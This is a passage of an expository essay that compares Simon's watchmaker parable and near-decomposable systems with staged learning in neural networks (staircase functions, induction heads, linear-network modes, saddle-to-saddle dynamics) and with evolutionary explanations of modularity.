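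How much the safe clicks also depends on the method used to open it. Gaussian elimination, a standard algebraic method, solves the parity problem quickly when the answers contain no errors. Researchers believe that with even a little noise in the answers, no method can take fewer than roughly n<sup>k</sup> steps. Parities are still a common test, and *Sometimes less is more* (2026) uses noisy ones to compare transformers with simpler networks.

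In one of their smaller experiments, Barak and colleagues found a deep network that learned a parity function almost perfectly when they trained all its layers together, but never did better than chance when they trained the layers one after another. No layer was useful by itself while the others were untrained, so this network did not develop from useful subassemblies of the kind Simon described.

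### Staircases, where each step makes the next one audible

Suppose the right answer is y = x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, where the inputs are again +1 or −1 at random. Take a single unit that adds up u = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + … and gives out u + u²/2 + u³/6. Its loss is minus the average of *y* times its output, so it is rewarded for agreeing with *y*. Gradient descent then pushes each weight w<sub>i</sub> by the average of y·x<sub>i</sub>·(1 + u + u²/2). Most terms average to zero, and if the weights on irrelevant inputs are zero, the pushes are

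on w₁: 1 + w₂ + w₂w₃ + ½(w₁² + w₂² + w₃²)

on w₂: w₁ + w₁w₂ + w₁w₃

on w₃: w₁w₂ + w₁w₃.

If the target were only the last product, x₁x₂x₃, the pushes would be w₂w₃, w₁w₃ and w₁w₂. The table compares the two targets as the weights grow.

| Weights (w₁, w₂, w₃) | Pushes for x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ | Pushes for x₁x₂x₃ alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 0.5, 0, 0 | 1.125, 0.5, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
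| 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 1.75, 0.75, 0.25 | 0, 0, 0.25 |

With the sum as the target, w₁ has a clear gradient from the start. Once w₁ has grown, w₂ has one too, and then w₃. With the single product, every gradient is zero when the weights are all zero. If the weights start at random values around 0.01, each gradient is only about 0.0001.

Sums of this kind are called staircases. In *The staircase property*, Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2021) trained a five-layer network with 30 inputs on a staircase of ten steps. The network learned the steps in order until the error had almost vanished. The same network with the same settings made no progress when trained on the tenth product alone.

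Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, measure this contrast with a number they call the leap. It is the largest number of new inputs that any one product in the target brings in, when the products are ordered to make that number as small as possible. The staircase above has a leap of 1, and x₁x₂x₃x₄ alone has a leap of 4. They conjecture that, with *d* inputs, SGD needs about *d* steps when the leap is 1 and about d<sup>L−1</sup> steps when the leap L is larger. With 100 inputs, that is roughly a hundred steps for the staircase and a million for x₁x₂x₃x₄, ignoring constants. Their proof covers a narrower class of targets and a two-layer network trained under special rules. *The merged-staircase property* (2022) had already shown that a leap of 1 is necessary, and nearly sufficient, for learning in a number of steps proportional to *d*.

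Adding terms to a target can thus make it much easier to learn. By the conjecture, a product of ten inputs takes about d<sup>9</sup> steps to learn, but adding the product of the first five reduces this to about d<sup>4</sup>. This closely resembles Simon's argument. Hora's time grows exponentially with the number of parts he must join without a break, but only in proportion to the size of the watch. For SGD, the exponent depends on how many inputs it must find at once without a cue, not on the total number of inputs it must find.

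A more recent result resembles Hora's method even more closely. *Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks* (2026) studies targets that combine inputs into pairs, pairs into fours, fours into eights and so on. With eight inputs, the terms are x₁x₂, x₃x₄, x₅x₆ and x₇x₈, then x₁x₂x₃x₄ and x₅x₆x₇x₈, and finally the product of all eight. Ren, Wang and Lee prove that a network with about one layer per level can learn such a target efficiently. Networks with a fixed number of layers cannot even approximate it as the number of inputs grows, provided their activation functions are smooth and their weights are not too large. Simon likewise estimated that the time to evolve a system is proportional to its number of levels.

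Results on staircase functions show that gradient descent learns much faster when a task has useful intermediate steps. These steps come from the target, and the training procedure does not create them when a network is trained on a single product.

### Circuits built from earlier pieces

Real networks also contain circuits made of several pieces. The best-known example is in transformers, the networks behind today's language models. A transformer reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and its attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. An induction head continues repeated patterns, so if the text contains A followed by B, and later A again, the head predicts B. It depends on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, which marks each token with the one before it. The induction head then finds the token marked with A, which is B, and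 copies it.

*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) breaks this circuit down into five computations, such as attending to the previous token and copying the result to the output. These form three interacting subcircuits, which cause a sudden fall in the loss as they develop together. *Beyond Induction Heads* (2025) found that the circuit emerges in a single phase in the standard set-up, but that circuits emerge in several phases on a more complicated task. So the circuit has clear parts, but they do not always appear one at a time with a pause between them. One would expect this if each part were of little use without the others, as with the weights for x₁x₂x₃.

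Grokking is a more puzzling case, in which a network fits its training examples early but succeeds on new ones only after a long period of apparent stagnation. Barak and colleagues saw this when they trained on a limited set of parity examples using weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights. *Egalitarian Gradient Descent* (2025) proposes a modified gradient descent to shorten the delay and tests it on parities with up to 400 inputs.

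The most closely studied example is modular addition, in which the network adds two numbers *a* and *b* and gives the remainder after division by a fixed number such as 113. Nanda and Lieberum, whose work Barak and colleagues cite as further evidence of hidden progress, analyzed a small transformer that had learned this task. It converted the numbers into angles, so that adding them became a rotation. Such a network can score each possible answer *c* by cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113) for some whole number *k*, and the right answer gets the highest score. One value of *k* is enough in principle, but the right answer then scores 1 and the next best scores 0.998, so the network needs several values to separate them clearly.

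Each value of *k* makes the right answer stand out a little more, so the network could add them one by one, like subassemblies. The memorised answers that come first last for a long time, as a stable intermediate form should, but the general method does not appear to build on them.

### Whether the pieces stay intact

Simon's argument that hierarchies are common because they can be assembled faster depends on the intermediate forms surviving in the finished product. They do in Hora's watch, since nothing he does later changes a completed unit. Simon gave a similar example from history. After Alexander's death, his empire broke up into some of the major subsystems from which he had assembled it.

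Gradient descent keeps changing every weight that has a nonzero gradient. In the staircase example, the push on w₁ rises from 1.125 to 1.75 as w₂ grows from 0 to 0.5, so w₁ keeps changing while w₂ is being learned. (With a squared-error loss, the pushes would shrink as the output came to fit the target.) The weight w₁ also appears in all three products, and no part of the unit computes x₁x₂ alone, so the unit never has separate parts even though it learns in stages.

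Some of the mathematical results avoid this problem by using training procedures that don't allow the pieces to change. In the proof in their 2021 staircase paper, Abbe and colleagues train one unit at a time and hold all the others fixed. Ren and colleagues train layer by layer and keep a single copy of each useful product. These proofs show how a network can reach a complicated function, but they don't show whether ordinary training would keep the pieces intact.

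The pauses between stages aren't evidence of stable pieces either. Abbe and colleagues describe training on functions with large leaps as moving from one saddle point to the next. At a saddle point the loss is flat but falls away in at least one direction, so the weights eventually leave, whereas Simon required his intermediate forms to be at least locally stable. Such pauses also occur in networks without activation functions, where they can be studied exactly.

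Gerbelot and Mourrat (2026), in *Singular perturbations and hierarchical learning in two-layer neural networks*, examined what happens to the parts a network has already learned when all its weights keep training. Their network is infinitely wide, and its second layer learns much faster than its first. The target is an unknown curve applied to one hidden direction in the input. The network learns the curve's constant part first, then its linear part, and then starts on its quadratic part, each on a longer timescale. An earlier analysis of the quadratic stage left out the parts already learned, much as one ignores the weak links between rooms in the short run. Gerbelot and Mourrat show that these parts cannot be left out, because they continue to influence the quadratic stage in an essential way. As that stage begins, a small fraction of the units grow a great deal, while the weights of the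 rest change in a way that preserves what the network has learned.

Something similar happens in language models. Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, followed the induction circuit in three models with about a billion active parameters each, at ten points in training. The circuit formed within roughly the first 2% of training, but the overlap between its heads at that time and those in the final circuit was only 0.29 to 0.33. Overlap here is the number of heads in both circuits divided by the number in either, so two circuits of six heads that share three would score 0.33. Some strong early heads had faded, and others had joined late.

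Xu also switched off groups of heads to see which still mattered. Early induction heads that had become attention sinks, which attend mostly to the first token whatever the text, no longer contributed. Those that now attended to earlier occurrences of the current token were still important to the circuit, although they no longer passed the test for induction heads. The real turnover may therefore be smaller than the overlap suggests. The study used sequences of random tokens, so it does not show whether the same heads handle repetition in ordinary text.

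Whole abilities can disappear as well. In-context learning is a transformer's ability to pick up a task from examples in its input, without any change to its weights. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained transformers on artificial data that allowed either in-context learning or recall of answers stored in the weights. In-context learning emerged first, then often gave way to recall while the training loss kept falling. Continued training, rather than any interruption, dismantled a working method because another one reduced the loss further.

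Several of the same researchers later identified which parts of the network had changed, in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025). They gave a two-layer transformer two labeled handwritten characters and a third character to label. At first the network looked for the matching character and copied its label. Later it used its stored knowledge to choose between the two labels it was given. During this switch, the attention heads in the second layer hardly changed, while those in the first layer switched from attending to the previous token to attending to the current one.

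To confirm this, they put the final second-layer weights into earlier versions of the network, which behaved much as before, except in the initial period before the circuit had formed. When they froze the first layer at some point in training, the network's behaviour stopped changing. The second layer is thus a good example of a stable intermediate form, since it survived and became part of a different mechanism. The first layer did not survive. The two methods shared the second layer while competing, so they were never separate parts.

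Even if every piece stayed intact, the network might not be nearly decomposable. The parable is about how a hierarchy can form, not how strongly the finished subassemblies act on one another. Simon claimed only that "at least some kinds" of hierarchic systems are approximately nearly decomposable.

### Forgetting as the nearest thing to a phone call

One kind of interruption does destroy work in training. A network that learns one task and then trains only on another often loses much of its ability at the first, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Moser and colleagues measured the links between layers while trying to prevent this.

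Training on a second task can undo part of what a network learned from the first. Suppose a network outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and both weights start at zero. Task A has the input (1, 0) and the right answer 1, so gradient descent moves w₁ to 1. Task B has the input (1, 1) and the right answer 0. The network outputs 1, and gradient descent corrects this by subtracting 0.5 from each weight. Its answer to task A is now 0.5, so half of the earlier progress is gone. The weights 1 and −1 would have solved both tasks, but training on B alone does not reach them.

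If training now alternates between the tasks, the error on task A halves with each round, and the weights approach 1 and −1. Ordinary training mixes the examples of all tasks at random, so each interruption lasts only a moment and the next few batches repair the damage. This is another reason why most networks rarely face interruptions like the phone calls in Simon's parable.

Tempus also loses only the unfinished watch he is holding, whereas training on task B harms finished work. This happens because both tasks use the weight w₁. If task B had used the input (0, 1), it would have changed only w₂, and task A would have lost nothing. Separate weights would protect a network against forgetting, as Hora's subassemblies protect him against phone calls. But task A does not appear in the loss while the network trains on task B, so the gradient does not push the network to use separate weights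 for the two tasks.

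## Networks that learn one mode at a time

Linear networks, which have no activation functions, can only compute weighted sums of their inputs. They are too limited for most practical uses, but their training is still complicated because the output depends on products of weights from different layers. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, solved the training dynamics exactly for a network with one hidden layer and a special kind of starting point. In this solution, learning splits into independent pieces that finish at different times, which resembles the short run and long run of a nearly decomposable system. But the difference in timing does not come from weak links, and the pieces are not groups of weights.

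### One equation for each mode

The network turns an input x into W₂W₁x, where W₁ holds the weights into the hidden units and W₂ the weights out of them. If the inputs are whitened, meaning that they have mean zero and variance 1 and are uncorrelated with one another, then the loss, half the average squared error, is half the sum of the squared entries of M − W₂W₁, plus a constant. Here M is the matrix of correlations between inputs and right answers.

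The singular value decomposition splits any matrix into modes:

M = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each mode pairs an input pattern v with an output pattern u, and its strength s measures how closely the two go together. The input patterns of different modes are perpendicular, and so are their output patterns. In data about living things, the contrast between animals and plants might be a strong mode because it predicts many features at once, while the contrast between two kinds of finch would be a weak one.

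Let p<sub>k</sub> = W₁v<sub>k</sub> be the list of activations that input pattern *k* causes in the hidden units, and let q<sub>k</sub> = W₂ᵀu<sub>k</sub> be the list of how strongly each hidden unit drives output pattern *k*. The product p<sub>k</sub>·q<sub>k</sub> is how much of mode *k* the network has learned so far, and training should bring it to s<sub>k</sub>. The product p<sub>k</sub>·q<sub>j</sub> is how much of input pattern *k* comes out as the wrong output pattern *j*, and it should end at zero. Gradient descent with very small steps follows the equation

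τ dp<sub>k</sub>/dt = (s<sub>k</sub> − p<sub>k</sub>·q<sub>k</sub>) q<sub>k</sub> − Σ<sub>j≠k</sub> (p<sub>k</sub>·q<sub>j</sub>) q<sub>j</sub>,

and q<sub>k</sub> follows the same equation with p and q exchanged. Here τ is one divided by the step size. In the first term the two layers help each other, since larger weights in one make the other grow faster. The sum is the interaction between modes, and it makes the equations hard to solve in general.

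Saxe and colleagues therefore chose starting weights for which the interaction vanishes. Suppose that p<sub>k</sub> and q<sub>k</sub> point in the same direction among the hidden units, that they have the same length, and that the directions of different modes are perpendicular. Every wrong product p<sub>k</sub>·q<sub>j</sub> is then zero and stays zero. If *g* is the common length of p<sub>k</sub> and q<sub>k</sub>, the equation reduces to τ dg/dt = g(s − g²). The learned amount is a = g², so

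τ da/dt = 2a(s − a).

Nothing in this equation refers to any other mode. Its solution from a small starting value a₀ is an S-shaped curve:

a(t) = s / (1 + (s/a₀ − 1)e<sup>−2st/τ</sup>).

The mode is half learned at time (τ/2s)·ln(s/a₀ − 1). Strong modes are therefore learned earlier, and the time is roughly proportional to 1/s.

If two modes with s = 4 and s = 1 both start from a = 0.001, and τ = 1, the strong mode is half learned at time 1.04, when the weak mode has reached only 0.8% of its final value. The weak mode is half learned at time 3.45.

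| Time | Strong mode (final value 4) | Weak mode (final value 1) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 8.50 |
| 1 | 1.71 | 0.007 | 3.12 |
| 1.5 | 3.90 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 4.00 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 4.00 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 4.00 | 0.75 | 0.03 |

The loss falls steeply, barely changes for a while and then falls again. If we start from a millionth instead of a thousandth, the halfway times become 1.90 and 6.91. Rising from 10% to 90% of the final value takes 0.55 for the strong mode and 2.2 for the weak one, whatever the starting value. Smaller initial weights therefore lengthen the wait before each rise but not the rise itself, which makes the steps look sharper.

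### Why the weak mode is late

In the building with two rooms, the weak link determined the speed of the slow stage. In the linear network, the two modes do not interact, and the weak mode is learned later because its signal in the data is four times weaker. It would follow the same curve if the strong mode were missing from the data. If both modes had strength 4, the network would learn them at the same time, and the coupling between them would still be zero.

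The late stage also lacks the long-run behavior that Simon and Ando proved, in which groups affect one another through their aggregates. The strong mode does not affect the weak one, either in detail or through an aggregate.

This learning process can still count as decomposable, and more completely than Simon required, if the modes are the groups. But a mode is not a group of weights. The lists p<sub>k</sub> and q<sub>k</sub> have an entry for every hidden unit, and the exact solution works for any set of perpendicular directions.

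A network with two hidden units shows how little the learning curve depends on this choice. Let the right answers be y₁ = 4x₁ and y₂ = x₂, which gives the same two modes as before. In one solution, unit 1 handles the strong mode alone and unit 2 the weak mode alone. In another, the activations of the units are

h₁ = 1.2x₁ + 0.8x₂ and h₂ = 1.6x₁ − 0.6x₂,

and the outputs are

y₁ = 1.2h₁ + 1.6h₂ and y₂ = 0.8h₁ − 0.6h₂.

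The unwanted terms cancel, and the outputs are again exactly 4x₁ and x₂. Deleting unit 1 from the tidy network makes y₁ zero but leaves y₂ correct. In the mixed network, the same deletion changes y₁ to 2.56x₁ − 0.96x₂ and y₂ to −0.96x₁ + 0.36x₂, so both are wrong.

The mixed weights are the tidy ones with the hidden layer rotated. If the starting weights differ by the same rotation, the two networks have identical learning curves, including the two separate steps. Separate learning times are therefore not evidence of separate parts. A random start almost never lines up with individual units, so we should expect mixed weights. The mixed network does divide cleanly if we count the two directions in the hidden layer as its parts, but we need the modes of the data to find those directions.

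### How the weights come to be aligned

Training doesn't start with weights lined up with the data, but gradient descent lines them up if they start small. While the weights are tiny, the products p·q are negligible and the equations reduce to τ dp/dt = s·q and τ dq/dt = s·p. The sum p + q then grows as e<sup>st/τ</sup> and the difference p − q shrinks as e<sup>−st/τ</sup>. For the mode with s = 4, the sum is 7.4 times larger by time 0.5 and the difference has shrunk to 14% of its original size. The two lists thus become nearly equal in direction and length. The squared length of the weights has grown at most 55-fold by then, so if it started at a millionth, the network's output is still practically zero.

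The modes must also become perpendicular to one another. Random directions in a wide hidden layer are already nearly perpendicular, and the interaction term removes much of the remaining overlap. Once the network has learned the strong mode, any part of the weak mode's weights that lies along the strong mode's direction shrinks at rate s₁ − s₂ = 3, while the rest grows at rate 1. Saxe and colleagues describe this as a repulsive force between modes.

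They also trained networks from small random weights on 32 items with 1,000 features each. The modes rose along curves close to the formula, though interaction between the modes delayed them somewhat. A network with activation functions followed similar curves, but they warn that this similarity likely depends on the problem.

Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021), in *Neural Networks as Kernel Learners*, called the early stage "silent alignment" because the weights align with the task before the loss has changed much. For a single output, they found that alignment takes a time of order 1/s and that the loss starts to fall at a time of order (1/s)·ln(s/σ²), where σ² is the initial variance of the weights. They tracked alignment using the tangent kernel, which measures how much a training step on one example changes the output for another. In a network with activation functions, trained on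 1,000 whitened images of handwritten zeros and ones, the kernel had aligned with the labels by about time 50, and the loss began to fall at around 300.

*Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (Martin, Bach and Biroli, 2026) analyzes networks that learn a very large number of modes, letting the numbers of inputs, hidden units and outputs grow together. One layer starts at zero and the other at random perpendicular directions of a small size set by a number ρ. The directions again align early, while the loss is flat. After a time of c·ln(1/ρ), the network has learned the modes with strengths above 1/(2c), provided it has enough hidden units. Because so many strengths are close together, the loss falls smoothly, without steps, as the network learns the modes from strongest to weakest. Each mode's direction still settles before its strength grows, so the absence of separate stages is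 not evidence of entangled learning either.

### From saddle to saddle

When the network has learned the strong mode but not the weak one, it is near a saddle point, where the loss falls only in directions that make the weak mode grow. Training from small weights therefore seems to move from one saddle point to the next, learning one more mode each time.

Jacot, Ged and colleagues (2021), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks*, tried to establish this for linear networks of any depth. Their theorem covers only the first step, in which training moves from near zero to a saddle where each layer's matrix has rank one. During this step, a network of any width behaves like one with a single unit in each layer, up to a rotation that spreads that unit's role across the real units. They conjectured that each later step raises the rank by one, and supported this with experiments. In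 one, a four-layer network fitted a matrix of rank 3, and its loss had three plateaus. A proof of the later steps has to rule out that training approaches the next saddle from a direction that leaves it stuck there.

Depth makes the waits much longer. If the initial weights have scale α, a network with two layers of weights leaves the first saddle after a time proportional to ln(1/α), and one with L > 2 layers leaves it after a time proportional to α<sup>−(L−2)</sup>. At α = 0.01, the factor is 4.6 for two layers and 10,000 for four.

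The small batches of stochastic gradient descent also add noise. Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, assumed that the weights were aligned and equal in size across layers, and found that each mode again follows its own equation, now with a random term. The noise along a mode peaks before the network has fully learned that mode, then dies out unless the labels are noisy. In their experiments, which did not enforce these assumptions, the networks still learned the modes from strongest to weakest, but took longer.

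Activation functions alter this pattern more. *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* (Rawal and DeWeese, 2026) studies deep networks with smooth activation functions and a single output. The target is a sum of several features, each a curved function of the input along its own direction. The network starts learning all of these features together as it leaves the first saddle, rather than one by one. When its weights are near zero, the network is almost linear, so it responds only to the linear part of the target. With one output, that part is a single vector, the average of y·x. The escape time is proportional to 1/Γ, where Γ is the length of this vector, if other properties of the problem stay similar.

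Suppose the target has two features, each depending on a different input, and the two inputs have a correlation of 0.5. If the features have weights 2 and 1, Γ is 3.2 times a constant that depends on the activation function. If the weights are 2 and −1, the contributions partly cancel and Γ is 1.5 times the same constant, so the network should take about twice as long to escape. Two features can therefore strongly affect each other's timing and still appear in a single step. The analysis covers only this first escape, and the network may separate the features later.

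Activation functions also make it more plausible that a stage of learning belongs to particular units. They act on each unit separately, so rotating the hidden layer changes what the network computes, and the network can no longer spread a mode across its units arbitrarily. Kumar and Haupt (2025), in *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit*, examined saddles at which the incoming and outgoing weights of some hidden units are zero. They proved that near such a saddle, these weights stay small for a long time while their direction converges. In their experiments, training then moved to another saddle of the same kind, where new units had nonzero weights.

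Learning one mode at a time is the best case for identifying a network's parts from the stages of its training. Kumar and Haupt say that nobody has yet established the whole saddle-to-saddle course in deep networks. In their fully connected networks, units that switch on late can also exchange signals with the earlier ones, so they need not be weakly linked to the rest.

### Correlated inputs and large initial weights

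The modes learn independently when the inputs are whitened, but real data rarely are. They also learn independently from correlated inputs if their input patterns match the inputs' principal components. A mode whose input pattern has variance *d* then follows τ da/dt = 2a(s − d·a), which involves no other mode.

In general, the inputs' independent patterns do not match the input patterns of the modes. Suppose the targets are again y₁ = 4x₁ and y₂ = x₂, but the two inputs have a correlation of 0.8. The matrix M now has modes with strengths of about 5.27 and 0.27 instead of 4 and 1, and each mode mixes both inputs and both outputs. The inputs' independent patterns are their sum and their difference, which match neither mode's input pattern. Learning the strong mode therefore produces some wrong output for the weak one, which the network must correct as training continues. Atanasov and colleagues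 found that in such cases the kernel must keep turning while the loss falls, so it is not fully aligned before visible learning starts.

Large initial weights remove the stages. The products p<sub>k</sub>·q<sub>j</sub> between different modes are then large from the start, so the solution for separate modes does not apply to the weights. In very wide networks the weights hardly need to move, and Jacot and colleagues show that the product of all the layers changes as if gradient descent were adjusting a single matrix. With whitened inputs and squared error, every entry of M − W₂W₁ shrinks at the same rate. Strong and weak modes are then half learned at the same time, although neither affects the other in the output.

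Starting from small weights also changes which solution the network reaches when the data allow more than one. Jacot and colleagues trained networks to fill in a 30-by-30 matrix of rank one from 20% of its entries. Networks that started from small weights predicted the missing entries almost perfectly. Those that started from large weights learned matrices of nearly full rank and did no better on the missing entries than guessing zero for all of them. Small starting weights favour simple overall functions, but a network can still use every hidden unit to represent a rank-one matrix.

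### Pathways that race for the same mode

So far each mode has had only one route through the network. Larger networks have several routes that could do the same job, and these interact strongly because they reduce the same error. Suppose two pathways can both supply a mode with s = 1, that both start from 0.001, and that one learns four times as fast. Their equations are

τ da/dt = 8a(1 − a − b) and τ db/dt = 2b(1 − a − b).

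The fast pathway ends with 99.4% of the mode and the slow one with 0.6%, because the slow pathway has no gradient left once the fast one has removed the error. On its own, the slow pathway would have learned the whole mode, reaching the halfway point at time 3.45.

Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen (2022), in *The Neural Race Reduction*, worked out which pathways win such races. They studied linear networks in which the experimenters set gates in advance to switch pathways on or off for each input. The gates let the network as a whole compute nonlinear functions. The dynamics again reduce to one equation per mode in each layer, provided the correlation matrices for the different pathways share the same patterns, a condition like the one for correlated inputs.

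The main example has M kinds of input and M kinds of output, and each of the M² tasks is to carry a signal from one kind of input to one kind of output. The mapping is the same for every task. A network could give each task its own pathway, or send all of them through one shared middle layer. If P tasks use a pathway, its middle layer learns at a rate proportional to P and its outer layers at a rate proportional to √P. When M is 10 and the weights are the same size, the fully shared pathway's middle layer learns 100 times as fast as that of a pathway with a single task, and its outer layers learn 10 times as fast, so the shared pathway learns the mapping first.

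Sharing a pathway also helped the networks handle combinations they had not trained on. On handwritten digits, with 100 ways of transforming the input and 100 of transforming the output, the networks handled untrained combinations almost perfectly after training on about 40% of the 10,000 possible combinations. With fewer combinations, the shared pathway does not reliably dominate. Networks that started with large weights learned the trained combinations but failed on the others, because each kind of input kept its own internal representation.

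This is the reverse of Simon's argument, in which Hora's separate units prevailed because they were faster to assemble. Here separate pathways lose to shared ones because they learn more slowly. The example favours sharing, since all the tasks need the same mapping and sharing it has no drawback. But whenever tasks have something in common, gradient descent can favour connecting them through shared weights because the network learns faster that way.

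### When one skill waits for another

Different skills can also interact through the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. In *Physics of Skill Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on two unrelated parity tasks, with one counting ten times as much as the other in the loss. They used Adam, a common variant of gradient descent that rescales each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients. The less important task started to improve rapidly only after the network had learned the other, and took about twice as long in total as the first, rather than ten times as long. They call this the domino effect.

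To explain it, they built a simplified model in which each skill is a direction in weight space, perpendicular to the others. Plain gradient descent then learns the skills independently, and the one with less weight in the loss takes proportionally longer. The result differs with SignGD, an optimiser that uses only the sign of each weight's gradient and so moves every weight by the same amount.

Suppose a network has four weights, and the downhill direction is (10, 10, 10, 10) for the strong skill and (1, −1, 1, −1) for the weak skill. These directions are perpendicular, and their sum is (11, 9, 11, 9). Plain gradient descent steps in proportion to this sum, so its progress on the weak skill is 11 − 9 + 11 − 9 = 4, the same as it would be without the strong skill. SignGD steps by (1, 1, 1, 1), so its progress on the weak skill is zero. Once the strong skill is learned and its gradient is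 zero, SignGD steps by (1, −1, 1, −1), and its progress on the weak skill rises to 4.

This also explains the factor of two. Each skill needs all the weights to move for the same length of time in the direction that improves it, however small its gradient, so the weak skill is learned after two such periods. In the simplified model, the ratio of the two learning times levelled off at 2 with SignGD. With Adam it kept growing, but more slowly than with plain gradient descent. When Liu and colleagues added more skills, only the first few showed clear domino steps, and only when the skills' weights in the loss differed greatly.

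The Hessian, which describes coupling under plain gradient descent, has no terms linking the two skills in this model, because their directions are perpendicular and their losses add. The interaction comes from the optimiser. The weak skill is learned late because the strong one determines which way nearly every weight moves. In the linear network the weak mode was also learned late, but the strong one had no effect on it. Both models produce a learning curve with two steps, so we cannot tell from the curve alone whether the things learned interact strongly or not at all.

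## Why evolution and engineering favour loosely linked parts

Simon's parable of the watchmakers applies to things that form when smaller things meet and stick together. A multicelled organism instead develops from a single cell, whose descendants specialise while staying attached to one another. Simon pointed out this gap in his abstract for the Konrad Lorenz Institute's 2000 workshop *Modularity*. Organisms still consist of organs, tissues and cells, so he needed a second argument that does not depend on assembly.

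In 2002 Simon proposed that nearly decomposable organisms gain fitness much faster than others under mutation, crossover and natural selection, and therefore reproduce faster. Biologists and engineers have described several other advantages of loosely linked parts, each of which depends on particular conditions.

### Selection acts on the whole organism

Natural selection acts on an organism's total fitness, and on an organ only through its contribution to that total, as Callebaut (2007) explains in *Herbert Simon's Silent Revolution*. If total fitness is the sum of the organs' contributions, selection on the total is enough to improve each organ. A mutation that raises the liver's contribution by one unit then raises total fitness by one unit in every body, so its carriers leave more offspring on average and the mutation spreads.

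Now suppose the liver interacts with the heart. The mutation adds one unit of fitness in bodies with one type of heart and subtracts one unit in bodies with the other. If both types are equally common, the average effect is zero and selection does not spread the mutation, although half the population would benefit from it.

Crossover, the mixing of two parents' genes in their offspring, also works better when each part adds to fitness independently of the others. Suppose one parent's liver adds 3 to its fitness and its heart adds 1, while the other parent's liver adds 1 and its heart adds 3. Each parent has a fitness of 4, but a child with the better liver and the better heart has a fitness of 6. If each parent's liver and heart had adapted to each other, that child might be less fit than either parent.

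Callebaut reports that Simon, shortly before his death, was excited about a simulation that Frenken and others had published in 1999. They used a genetic algorithm, a program that evolves a population of candidate solutions. Their nearly decomposable organisms soon became fitter than the others and displaced them, which required the two kinds to compete. Selection cannot favour an organism for improvements that its descendants have yet to make, so the loosely linked kind spreads only after it has become fitter.

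Other simulations give less support to the idea that evolution favours loosely linked parts. The programme of ISHPSSB (2001), a conference on the history and philosophy of biology, describes a talk about selection on many genes at once, where even apparently unrelated elements became tied together in an interaction across the whole organism. Watson (2002) simulated systems with clear but strongly interacting modules. Gradual change kept getting stuck at local optima, but sexual recombination solved these systems easily. Recombination can therefore make use of parts too strongly linked to be nearly decomposable in Simon's sense.

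The argument about speed doesn't follow from the Simon–Ando theorem either. Shpak and colleagues applied the theorem to populations and concluded that it does not appear to fit other forms of decomposition that matter in evolution.

### Genes that affect many traits

A lineage can adapt only if random mutations sometimes improve it. In *Complex Adaptations and the Evolution of Evolvability*, Wagner and Altenberg (1996) called this capacity evolvability and argued that it depends on how genes map onto traits. In a modular map, each gene mainly affects traits that serve the same function and has few effects on other traits.

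A small calculation shows why this helps. Suppose that each trait lowers fitness by the square of its distance from its best value. One trait is one unit away from its best value, and all the others are already there. A mutation moves *k* traits by an amount *s*, including the first one in the right direction. The first trait then gains 1 − (1 − s)², or 2s − s², and each of the others loses s². The net gain is

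2s − ks².

A mutation of size s in a gene that affects k traits is useful only if s is below 2/k, and its largest possible gain is 1/k, when s = 1/k. A mutation in a gene that affects only the first trait could correct that trait completely. If the gene affects 20 traits, a mutation could achieve at most 5% of that gain, and any change larger than 0.1 would do harm.

This explains why a modular map is useful but not how it evolves. In his abstract for the KLI workshop, Altenberg notes that modularity in the genome is hard to explain by selection because it is a property of the changes possible for an organism, not a trait of the organism itself. He proposes that a new gene survives only if it brings an advantage without disturbing existing adaptations, so the genes that accumulate tend to have narrow effects. Selection on new genes therefore also selects the kinds of change that later mutations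 can make.

### Goals that change but share subgoals

Kashtan and Alon (2005), in *Spontaneous Evolution of Modularity and Network Motifs*, evolved small logic circuits out of NAND gates, which output 0 only when both inputs are 1. One goal was to compute (X XOR Y) AND (Z XOR W) from four inputs, where XOR means that exactly one of the two inputs is 1. The other goal had OR in place of AND. The goal stayed fixed in the control runs and switched between these two every 20 generations in the other runs.

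The circuits became tangled under a fixed goal, but under switching goals they developed one part for each XOR and a third that combined the two results. The circuits evolved under switching goals also scored clearly higher on a measure of modularity that compares a network with random ones. Kashtan and Alon saw the same contrast in small neural networks that looked at four pixels on the left and four on the right, and had to report whether there was an object on both sides, or on at least one side.

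Separate parts are worthwhile because the goals share subgoals. A circuit with two separate XOR parts, each built from four NAND gates, can keep those eight gates when the goal switches and change only the two or three that combine the parts. A tangled circuit may need changes almost everywhere, which random mutation is unlikely to produce in 20 generations. If the goals had nothing in common, no part would be worth keeping. A tangled circuit that works is as fit as one with separate parts if the goal never changes.

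*Evolution of Modularity*, a forum post about these experiments, adds that circuits reached a given level of performance much faster with switching goals than with a fixed one, even though they had to keep changing their behaviour. The post offers no quantitative evidence that natural environments change in this way, but says qualitative examples are easy to spot. For instance, different bacteria must swim towards or away from different chemicals, and have separate components for sensing, processing and motion.

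### Links that cost something

Modular networks can also evolve without changing goals. Nerve fibres take up space and use energy, and Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013) asked in *The Evolutionary Origins of Modularity* whether pressure to limit wiring is enough by itself to produce modularity. They evolved neural networks on the eight-pixel task with one unchanging goal, detecting an object on both sides. Selection depended on performance alone in the control runs, and also favoured networks with less wiring in the others.

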